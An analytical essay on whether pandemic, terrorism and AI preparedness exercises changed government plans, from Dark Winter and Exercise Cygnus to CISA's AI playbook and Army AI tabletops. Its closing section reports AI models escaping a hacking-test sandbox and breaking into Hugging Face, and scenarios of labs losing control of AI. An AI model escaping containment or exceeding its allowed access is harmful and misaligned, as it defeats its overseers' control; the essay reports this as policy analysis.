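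Dark Winter's connection to this campaign is weaker than its connection to the stockpile. Nunn had told the House subcommittee that doctors and nurses would need vaccine "right at the beginning" of a crisis. He was talking about setting doses aside, though Lakoff takes the remark as a call to vaccinate them well before any attack. In October 2001, Nunn told the Senate that early detection and a well-distributed stockpile would probably make vaccinating everyone unnecessary. O'Toole's advice weighed even more clearly against vaccinating in advance.

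The approaching war with Iraq is a more likely cause. *Germ Warfare*, a HuffPost opinion piece openly hostile to the administration, accuses Cheney and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, of exaggerating the smallpox threat while they were making the case for war. Its claims about their motives need better evidence. But Libby was already chief of staff in July 2001, when Hamre had his appointment, so he had probably known about Dark Winter for more than a year. The exercise's scenario also cast suspicion on Iraq, so it offered a vivid picture of the danger to anyone looking for one, whatever the designers had intended.

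The campaign also shows the limits of persuading senior officials. A few convinced officials with a budget could buy enough vaccine for the whole country, but to vaccinate half a million health workers, the government had to convince the workers too. They knew something about the vaccine's risks and had not taken part in the two-day exercise.

### What the focus on smallpox cost

Critics objected almost immediately that such exercises direct money to the wrong threats. The opening statement at another hearing of the House Committee on Government Reform (2002) mentioned Dark Winter and warned that "fear-based worst-case scenarios" could send scarce vaccines and supplies to the wrong places. Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, argued in autumn 2001 that terrorists tend to use the tools they know best. Conventional bombs were relatively easy to make, while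 spreading a disease effectively required solving several hard technical problems. The hijackings showed that terrorists could organise a complicated attack, but not that they could solve those problems.

Some of the people behind Dark Winter had similar worries about priorities. Hamburg told the House that money for new smallpox vaccine should not come from existing medical programmes. O'Toole told the Senate that work on a better anthrax vaccine had "limped along on a shoestring for years", and that half of local health departments could not connect to the internet. Health department staff were already working seven days a week to test samples from anthrax hoaxes. A little over a year later, the departments also had to help run a smallpox vaccination campaign.

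Defenders reply that preparing for an attack also protects people from natural disease. Shays made this argument when he opened the House hearing. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons expert at the Monterey Institute, gave the example of West Nile virus, which the same public health systems would help to detect, and Smithson agreed. This is a good argument for laboratories, trained doctors and disease surveillance, but a much weaker one for smallpox vaccine, which would be useless in an influenza epidemic. Dark Winter's influence is easiest to trace in the case of the vaccine.

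The best defence of the stockpile is that it was cheap insurance. The second Acambis contract cost $428 million, as CIDRAP's *Acambis wins new contract to supply 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine* (2001) reports, or about $1.50 for each American. If, for illustration, those doses would save 100,000 lives in a large attack, and the chance of needing them was one in 1,000, they would save 100 lives on average, at about $4.3 million each. American regulators at the time often accepted costs of about that size to save a life. If the chance was one in 100,000, each life would cost $428 million, and the money would have done far more good elsewhere. The case for the purchase therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was, which Dark Winter could not show.

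## Whether exercises made governments readier for real emergencies

It is harder to tell whether an exercise made a government better at handling an emergency than to count the vaccine doses it bought afterward. Covid-19 provided an unplanned test. Event 201 came too late to help anyone prepare, but Britain had held a national pandemic exercise more than three years before the virus arrived, and the United States had finished one in August 2019.

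The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel witnesses to give evidence, concluded that the country was ill prepared for a pandemic. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared in the world. The inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), by its chair, Heather Hallett, has a chapter on what British governments learned, or failed to learn, from their exercises.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

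Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services of England and Wales, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, in which councils, police and other local services plan for emergencies together. It consisted of four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths.

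The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately, and officials relied on memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into care homes, which would then have needed a lot of support. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and resources were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

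Cygnus succeeded in finding gaps. In February 2017 a ministerial subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, which the prime minister, Theresa May, called the greatest risk the country faced. The ministers agreed that the government should consider asking people without essential jobs to stay at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to stop a virus from spreading. But according to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion, that the existing plans were inadequate.

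The next month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, led jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. Its work plan covered draft emergency laws, care for adults, excess deaths and staff absence in important industries. The plan left out all three ideas the ministers had agreed to pursue.

### Why most of the lessons were unfinished

The board was supposed to finish everything by early 2018, but in June 2020, several months into the real pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

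The usual explanation is Brexit. From late 2018 officials moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. By January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, had paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential activities. The Readiness Board did not meet for a year after November 2018.

However, the work was late before Yellowhammer began to disrupt it. In August 2017 the head of the secretariat, Katharine Hammond, warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. In April 2018 two ministers told their colleagues that there was more to do and promised another update in early 2019. Hallett therefore concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Brexit.

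Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. These preparations were useful, but the extra staff could not make up for the lack of a plan to expand social care, which officials should have written in 2018.

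Another official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities. Pandemic planning will seldom be finished if it goes ahead only when nothing more urgent is happening.

The devolved governments had similar trouble. Scotland had not finished implementing eight of the 22 lessons when Covid-19 arrived, including those on expanding social care and checking that protective masks fitted staff. Officials in Wales seem to have waited for London to update the UK's 2011 influenza strategy before doing their own work. Northern Ireland's emergency planning office was in a "dire" state, according to an internal email of November 2019.

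Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". But the ministerial subcommittee that had asked for the board never met again after February 2017. An exercise can apparently make a minister more confident without making the country much safer, if the minister hears that somebody is dealing with the lessons and doesn't check.

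Many of the people who would have to act on the lessons of Cygnus were not given them. The organisers had put all the local resilience forums on the report's distribution list, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained it only in 2020, after another body went to court. Private care home providers and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from the findings either. This matters because councils and private companies provide most social care, which the exercise had identified as one of the weakest points.

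### The disease nobody rehearsed at scale

Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic that had already spread across the country, so players could practise coping with it but not stopping it. Hallett found that before 2020 no exercise in any of the four UK nations had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

British officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus, though, eight months before Cygnus. Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016, was about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a much deadlier relative of Covid-19. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants were interested in South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They discussed using hotels for isolation and whether the government had the legal power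 to confine people.

The organisers listed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. Some were partly done, but the briefing paper and the comparison were not completed, and the department paused its work on quarantine in East Asia to save staff time. The Local Government Association first heard of Alice in the autumn of 2022, a year after the government had disclosed it. Its chief executive said that knowing quarantine might be important would have changed local planning.

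Alice covered a more relevant disease than Cygnus did, but at a less relevant scale. Hallett complains that nobody in government considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that was both dangerous and widespread.

Some of the lessons dated back to June 2003, when Exercise Shipshape, held after Britain's first case of SARS, drew attention to contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Hallett writes that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

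South Korea and Taiwan expanded Covid testing much more successfully than Britain in early 2020. They had prepared for it after serious outbreaks of MERS and SARS, whereas Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS. This suggests that governments are more likely to spend money on preparation after a real outbreak than after an exercise, though two countries are too few to be sure.

The effect of the unfinished lessons is harder to judge. Hallett believes Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises. That is easy to believe for social care and protective equipment, but finishing every item on the Cygnus list would not have given the country mass testing, because the exercise did not deal with it. The inquiry also had the advantage of knowing which disease arrived. Two of its expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared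 for an epidemic of this size caused by an unknown germ.

### Exercise Pegasus and the new rules

Hallett recommended that the four governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the first outbreak through multiple waves over several years. The exercise should involve a wide range of responders and consider how to help vulnerable people. She also recommended that, after any civil emergency exercise, each government publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. Outside experts should challenge the design of the exercises, for example by asking what would happen if the disease were not influenza.

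Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was the first exercise to follow these recommendations. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, a minister called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a later statement on Parallel Parliament. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to reduce the damage after containment failed.

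Pegasus corrected two of the main faults of Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and giving players a chance to act before the virus had spread everywhere.

The government has been slower to publish the results. The health minister Ashley Dalton told Parliament that live play ended on 5 November 2025 (*Disease Control*, 2025). On Hallett's timetable, a report would have been due by early February 2026 and an action plan by early May. Instead, a minister said in January that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer and a report in the winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Officials who learned in October 2025 that a plan didn't work would therefore wait more than a year for the full findings, although the delay looks shorter if counted from the recovery phase.

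The government did use some of the findings sooner. On 25 March 2026 it published a new strategy, which draws on early results from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, on the trade website HEFMA, puts the investment behind it at about £1 billion. The trade magazine National Health Executive lists measures including a draft law for all kinds of pandemic, services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment. Exercises had identified the need for contact tracing in 2003. Until the full report appears, outsiders cannot see which lessons the government accepted.

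The UK government says the strategy, which runs to 2030, is a plan for rebuilding readiness, not for responding to a pandemic. It also says the strategy does not set out who would do what, so officials would still need a response plan.

According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), Scottish officials planned to test a new social care plan during Pegasus, the kind of follow-up that was missing after Cygnus. But the Nuffield Trust's *Better prepared perhaps, but no more resilient* (2026) argues that another pandemic would again expose how fragile social care is. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) called the country "underprepared" and most plans out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time. Both reports judge the whole system, so they cannot show what Pegasus achieved. The next exercise, due by 2028 if the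 government keeps to the three-year rule, will be a better test because it can show whether players run into the same problems.

### Crimson Contagion's short warning

American officials had much less time to act. The Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercises between January and August 2019. The office of Robert Kadlec, who had played in the CSIS version of Clade X, organised them. In the scenario, travellers bring a new influenza virus home from China, and doctors in Chicago are the first to detect it in the United States. The organisers projected that 110 million Americans would fall ill, 7.7 million would go to hospital and 586,000 would die.

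Unlike Clade X, Crimson Contagion tested the agencies that would have to respond, including those of 12 states. The last round, in August, was a functional exercise, in which staff practise coordinating from their own offices and emergency centres instead of talking around one table.

A draft report from October 2019, which the *New York Times* revealed in March 2020, described confusion at every level. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge. State officials and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was available, and cities and states made their own decisions about closing schools. The federal government lacked the money for a severe pandemic, and American factories could not make enough masks, ventilators and other supplies.

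Most of these problems recurred within months. When the newspaper asked what the government had done about the findings, officials pointed to an order President Trump had signed in September 2019 to modernise influenza vaccine production, and to a recent increase in funding for work on pandemic threats. The order addressed a real weakness, but it did not provide masks or settle who was in charge.

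The first American case of Covid-19 was confirmed in January 2020, about three months after the draft report. Nobody could have built new mask factories in that time, but within weeks, and at little cost, the government could have decided which agency would lead and told the states where to send their requests. Crimson Contagion is therefore weak evidence that exercises fail to produce lasting improvements, but stronger evidence that governments are slow to solve even problems that are cheap to fix.

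### One attack, two sets of exercises

Pandemics are too rare and too different from one another for a clean comparison between governments that rehearsed and those that did not. The Manchester Arena bombing gave researchers a better opportunity. A suicide bomber killed 22 people there on 22 May 2017, two months after the city's hospitals had practised for a similar attack.

They had held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a tabletop exercise for 108 health staff, mostly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates, on 29 March, ran in real time. Ambulance staff sent 187 casualties from a simulated attack at Manchester airport to hospitals, which practised treating them. Both exercises tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would take.

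Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester staff. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

The researchers compared the two groups' answers to 18 questions about their training and the response, and found a clear difference in only one. Staff who had taken part in exercises rated their own training higher, at 3.61 on average against 3.06. With 18 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but this difference (p = 0.001) remained significant after correcting for that. Staff rated their own performance at 4.06 and 3.94 on average, a gap that chance could easily explain. The two groups also gave similar ratings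 to coordination, communication and equipment.

Staff who had taken part in exercises were more confident in their training, but did not rate their own performance higher. The small sample may have hidden a difference, or experienced staff may have coped well without an exercise. Staff who had taken part also guided colleagues who had not. If the exercises helped everyone in this way, comparing the two groups would miss much of the benefit.

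The interviews provide better evidence because they describe particular decisions. One respondent had learned to keep operating theatre space for patients with head injuries, and did so on the night. Hospital staff had also used the exercises to fix problems with the blood supply. Another respondent said that managers adopted the new, unfinished casualty plan only because Socrates had given them confidence in it.

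Skryabina and colleagues acknowledge that their data are self-reported, so they go too far in calling their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Nobody compared treatment times or survival with and without the exercises. Three of the five researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped to test the plan, though they were not on the teams that ran the exercises. Still, it is unlikely that so many staff invented similar accounts of the same plan.

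The result is less favourable to tabletop exercises. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said that it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa (38%) said the same of Elsa, and eight of the 13 had been to both. Elsa was designed for commanders, while most respondents had worked directly with patients, so the survey may understate how useful it was. But the study offers little evidence that talking through an emergency is as good as practising the response.

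The police had also rehearsed, but fared much worse. In May 2016 Greater Manchester Police took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack on a shopping centre. The force duty officer, who takes command in the first minutes of an incident, was overwhelmed by the number of tasks. The same thing happened a year later during the real attack, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. By 26 minutes after the explosion, other responders were struggling to reach the officer by telephone. The officer denied having been overwhelmed, but the chairman of the public inquiry into the attack disagreed.

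The Independent reports that Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in July 2016 in the room where the bomb later exploded, and that a lawyer for the inquiry said the problems found in the exercises had all recurred to some degree on the night. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that they had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

The hospitals and the police differed in many ways besides their exercises, so comparing them is not an experiment. Still, the police had a year to act on their lesson and the hospitals had eight weeks, so the amount of time an organisation has seems to matter less than whether anyone uses it.

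### What the research has measured

RAND's 31 exercises with American health departments are useful because outsiders watched what participants did. Dausey and colleagues did not have to rely only on whether participants felt prepared. About half of the exercises were about smallpox, but nearly all the departments had trouble with the same things, whatever the disease:

- Many had no reliable way to reach doctors who worked outside hospitals.
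- Most waited for journalists to call before they said anything to the public.
- They delayed setting up a formal command structure, even as the outbreak grew.
- Their plans for extra treatment sites did not stand up to modest questioning, partly because the same nurses appeared on several hospitals' staff lists.

These observations of performance are stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey. But the researchers saw people discuss an outbreak rather than manage one, and they could not say how many departments had each problem because the design kept changing. The departments' strengths varied more than their problems. Some coastal departments worked well with other agencies, apparently because they had dealt with hurricanes.

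Dausey and colleagues also noticed fairly consistently that departments identified gaps they already knew about from earlier exercises or real emergencies but had not fixed. Staff said they lacked time or did not know how to make the change. More exercises of the same kind would presumably have revealed the same gaps again.

Wider searches of the literature have found little better evidence. For *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025), Chambers, Khan and colleagues started with 439 records, read 118 in full and kept 15 studies. Ten of the 15 evaluated a single exercise. The researchers checked how well each study described its methods, and only two gave enough information on every point. Many of the conclusions were the organisers' reflections on exercises they had designed themselves.

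Chambers and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, including the RAND series, to learn how to design exercises. They excluded studies that reported outcomes without any lessons about design. The included studies support advice such as choosing one main aim and training the facilitators, but they do not show that exercises run this way lead to a better response. Chambers and colleagues describe research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped.

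A newer review, *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026), found 13 studies of tabletop exercises for ambulance crews and others who respond to disasters before patients reach hospital. It sorted the results using a standard model for evaluating training, with an added level for performance during the exercise.

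| What researchers measured | Typical question | Studies out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did participants find the exercise useful? | 10 |
| Learning | Did they know more or feel more confident afterwards? | 10 |
| Performance in the exercise | Did they sort patients correctly or lead the team well? | 8 |
| Behaviour | Did they act differently at work or in an emergency? | 2 |
| Results | Did the organisation or the response improve? | 3 |

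Only the last two rows concern readiness outside the exercise, and they rest on three studies. The first, the Manchester study, relied on what staff remembered. Prashanth and colleagues list the same scenario for it as for Socrates, the real-time exercise, so part of the best evidence for tabletop exercises comes from a different kind of exercise. The second study looked at a course for 16 doctors, some of whom later took on roles in disaster planning or training. The third tracked hospital preparedness for two years after an exercise about a school bus crash.

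Randomised trials could provide better evidence. One of the 13 studies was a randomised trial with 83 paramedic students in Thailand, though it tested what they remembered after only one week. A health ministry that plans to run the same exercise in 40 districts could choose 20 at random to go first, then give all 40 an unannounced test six months later, timing how long each took to find laboratory staff or reach local doctors. This would separate the effect of the exercise from that of new money or a worried public, which Dausey and colleagues could not do, though it would not show how a district would handle a real pandemic.

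### How a lesson becomes a working plan

Turning a lesson in an after-action report into better performance in an emergency takes at least four steps. Somebody has to be responsible for the change, have the money and staff to make it, and work to a deadline. Then the organisation has to test the new arrangement, because a plan that looks complete on paper may still fail. The cases failed at different steps in this process.

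| Lesson | What happened next | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for quarantine (Exercise Alice) | The department gave the action to nobody | Owner |
| Expand social care (Exercise Cygnus) | A board took charge but lacked staff and passed its deadline | Staff, then the deadline |
| Settle who leads (Crimson Contagion) | Covid-19 arrived three months after the draft report | Quick decision |
| Relieve the police duty officer (Winchester Accord) | The police did not act for a year | Owner and deadline |
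| Fix known gaps (US health departments) | Staff had no time or did not know how | Staff and expertise |
| Share out casualties (Elsa and Socrates) | Hospitals tested the plan twice and then used it | None |

A lesson must pass every step, so a process that looks fairly reliable can lose most of its lessons. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of lessons will end in a tested improvement. Officials had completed eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus (36%) by June 2020, and a lesson could count as complete without a repeat test.

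Hallett's recommendations deal with three of the steps. Action plans must state which body will do what, governments must set timescales, and a new exercise every three years will test the system again. None of the recommendations sets money aside, because the inquiry regards spending as a decision for elected politicians. Funding was the first step to fail after Cygnus, and the recommendations leave it largely as it was, although the new strategy does have funding. The Cabinet Office now tracks the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, introduced in *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). The dashboard should at least make it harder for a minister to assume that someone else is doing the work.

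A shorter list of lessons may also help. At the end of later exercises, the RAND team had each health department choose up to three problems and start an action plan for them before participants left. Finishing three improvements is probably more useful than listing 22 lessons when the same few staff have to work on all of them.

Some problems can be fixed quickly. The inquiry into the Manchester attack found that a single radio channel would have let the emergency services share information, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service lists such a channel among the changes made in May 2017, the month of the bombing, and control rooms began testing it three times a day. The Winchester Accord exercise had shown in May 2016 that the police duty officer could be overwhelmed, and in June 2017 the emergency services got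 a dedicated telephone line to that officer. They held an unannounced exercise that November.

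## What AI exercises have changed so far

No public inquiry has examined an AI exercise the way Hallett examined Cygnus, so most of what is known about the effects of AI exercises comes from the people who ran them. The best evidence of an effect would be a law, rule or plan that cites an exercise as a source. An official's testimony about why they made a decision is weaker, because people misremember their reasons and are often polite about events they attended. Surveys before and after a session can show that players changed their opinions, but not that they acted on them. Organisers' own claims, by far the most common evidence, deserve the least weight.

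### CISA's two exercises and its playbook

The easiest case to trace is CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which ran two AI exercises in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025. The first exercise, on 13 June 2024, was a four-hour session for more than 50 specialists at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Participants included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir, OpenAI, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

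The clearest result was modest. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and companies whom to contact in government. Exercises are good at finding this kind of gap. His account is specific, though he belonged to the team that ran the session.

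The second exercise, later that year, included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the players tested a draft of the playbook, and the agency would use lessons from both exercises in the final version. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, a participant's account, also says that CISA applied what it had learned to the playbook. No other AI exercise has such a well-documented link to a government plan.

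But CISA had decided to write a playbook before it knew what the players would do. In a press release the day after the first exercise, it promised to publish the playbook by the end of the year. The exercises could therefore affect the playbook's contents, but not whether CISA wrote one. Comparing the draft that players tested with the final text would show how much the exercises affected it, but CISA does not seem to have published the draft.

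When the playbook was released, CISA said it explains how companies that develop, provide or use AI can voluntarily share information about incidents. It also sets out what the agency may do with that information, and relies on existing arrangements, including the Traffic Light Protocol and legal protections enacted in 2015. This is narrower than what RAND's players wanted, because the playbook covers how a company can tell the government about an attack but would not help a cabinet decide which machines to switch off.

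There seems to be no public account of anyone using the playbook in a real incident. Someone may have used it without disclosing this, because companies share incident information partly on the understanding that it will stay confidential. There is also no public sign that CISA has withdrawn or revised it.

The agency's position has become less secure, however. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026), a second-hand report from a site hostile to the administration, says that Republicans in Congress had voted to cut CISA's funding. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House promoted a new AI task force in the autumn and that public discussion of it left CISA out. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with the companies that run critical infrastructure. The second exercise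 had brought in those companies, and some of the contacts made in 2024 may be of little use if another part of government is now in charge.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a scenario workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They compared several possible futures instead of managing one crisis, so the workshop was more like a discussion of written scenarios than like RAND's simulated cabinets.

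Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how they chose the futures. They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possibilities. From these they selected five for the year 2030:

- AI is barely better than today.
- AI is much better and mostly under its users' control, but society as a whole has become vulnerable to its failures and misuse.
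- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- One country or company controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody controls the superintelligence that somebody has built.

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and people tend to neglect them. That is a sensible way to look for gaps in planning, but it makes the workshop's main finding less informative. The finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. A day spent on these five scenarios was unlikely to lead to any other conclusion, especially as the participants had received a background paper about them beforehand.

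Cass-Beggs and da Mota separately argue that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5%, the consequences would be so large that a government would be irresponsible not to have a plan. This may well be right, but their argument depends on the size of the stakes, not on anything that happened in Ottawa.

The recommendations range from retraining workers to preventing anyone in the world from building AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Few governments have endorsed anything like such a ban, so it would be useful to know whether Canadian intelligence officials supported it, but readers can't tell. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, and the published text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views.

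The Privy Council Office agreed to co-host the workshop before it took place, so its role shows that part of the Canadian government was already interested, not that the workshop influenced it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and hope to prompt discussion. No Canadian law, budget or policy is publicly known to credit the workshop.

### Emergency services and a laboratory in trouble

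The Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that campaigned for AI safety laws, held a session with Fairfax County, Virginia, on 30 January 2025. It took place in the building where the county coordinates its emergency services, and the players came from public safety agencies, federal agencies and national associations. After presentations on how AI was improving, they discussed how people could use existing AI tools to delay emergency responses, shut down services for long periods or make the public distrust first responders.

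This design had advantages over more ambitious ones. The players did not have to accept any assumption about superintelligence, and some of the people discussing a disrupted emergency line would have to keep it running. A county can also change its procedures faster than a national government can change a law.

The only public evidence is the organiser's press release, Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025). It quotes the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, as saying that the discussions should be a "wake-up call" for officials. The head of the National Emergency Number Association praised the collaboration. Neither named a procedure that anybody intended to change, and the release came out only five days after the session, too early to report a result. It would have been much more useful to follow up six months later and check,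 for example, whether the county had a new way to verify suspicious calls.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Players represented American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a leading AI laboratory that might have lost control of a system. The scenario then added signs of foreign interference and, later, a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI.

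In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), a participant, Peter Huang, says that the government had "no plan, no manual" for such events. CISA had published its playbook, a guide to sharing information, about three months earlier. Huang may not have known about it, or may have thought it didn't count as a plan for losing control of an AI system, but his remark alone isn't enough to tell which. The institute said the session would inform the next phase of its own research, which is not yet a result for the government.

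### The US Army's exercises for faster adoption

The US Army has instead used an exercise to seek advice from industry. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon, from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The half-day exercise was set in a future Indo-Pacific crisis, in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers asked the executives which existing AI products and techniques could give the defenders an advantage.

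The U.S. Army held a tabletop exercise with industry leaders to speed up its use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026). The Army planned to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads its cyber command, said he left with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product.

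An earlier exercise, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives. The Army says this exercise "launched" Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI models to troops in the field, automate parts of budgeting and manage supply chains with AI. This seems to be the most direct official statement crediting an AI exercise with a government programme, although the programme is meant to expand the use of AI rather than restrain it.

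The claim needs some caution because it comes from the Army's own public affairs office, and the Army may have planned the programme months before launching it at the meeting. The Army's leaders also already wanted to adopt AI quickly, and many of the executives work for companies that sell it, so nobody there had much reason to argue for going slower.

Still, the Army's exercises had an advantage that most warnings about AI lack, because Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who hosted the first one, could start a programme himself. Players who recommend an international agreement or a new law need many other people to act before anything happens, so their exercises look less effective even if they were equally persuasive.

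A frightening scenario like the Army's does not necessarily make officials more cautious about AI. An official who has just watched AI overwhelm human defenders may conclude that the Army should buy more of it. Some of RAND's Robot Insurgency players had drawn a similar conclusion.

### Looking for changed laws and changed minds

There is little to report apart from CISA's playbook and the Army's statement. No law or budget line in any country seems to cite an AI exercise as a reason for it. Jake Sullivan has not publicly credited the Biden White House's simulations of the AI race with any decision.

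The available evidence of what moved American politicians in 2026 points to causes other than exercises. In September, people familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. They said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The closest thing to a budget decision is a Republican effort to restore CISA's money and staff, which Raw Story links to the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

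The lack of public credit is stronger evidence against influence if officials usually acknowledge the exercises that influenced them. Suppose AI exercises had changed ten government decisions. If officials publicly credited the exercise half the time, the chance that all ten would go unacknowledged would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If they did so one time in 20, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Officials probably do not mention exercises often, so the lack of credit makes a large effect less likely but does not rule out a smaller one.

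AI exercises have also had little time to produce changes. CISA's first one took place less than two and a half years ago, and most of the others are more recent. But Dark Winter was followed by a congressional hearing within a month, and no AI exercise seems to have led to anything comparable.

There is even less evidence on whether exercises change opinions. There appears to be no published survey of officials' views on AI before and after an exercise, let alone one with a follow-up months later. Steven Adler says that playing the AI Futures Project's game changed how he thinks about AI risk, but he had worked at OpenAI and already took the subject seriously. Intelligence Rising's designers report what they observed in their games, but not what players believed beforehand.

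Such a survey would take little time or money. RAND has held hundreds of AI simulations, and it could have asked each player the same few questions for five minutes before and after, such as how likely a serious loss-of-control incident is within three years and which of five programmes deserves more money. Organisers could also randomly assign half of the invited officials to read a briefing on the same crisis instead, then question both groups again after six months. If both groups changed their answers by the same amount, the role-playing would have had no more effect on their views than the briefing. The obstacle may be that senior officials dislike filling in forms, or that organisers see little reason to risk a disappointing result.

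### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a real incident raised several of the problems players had discussed. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

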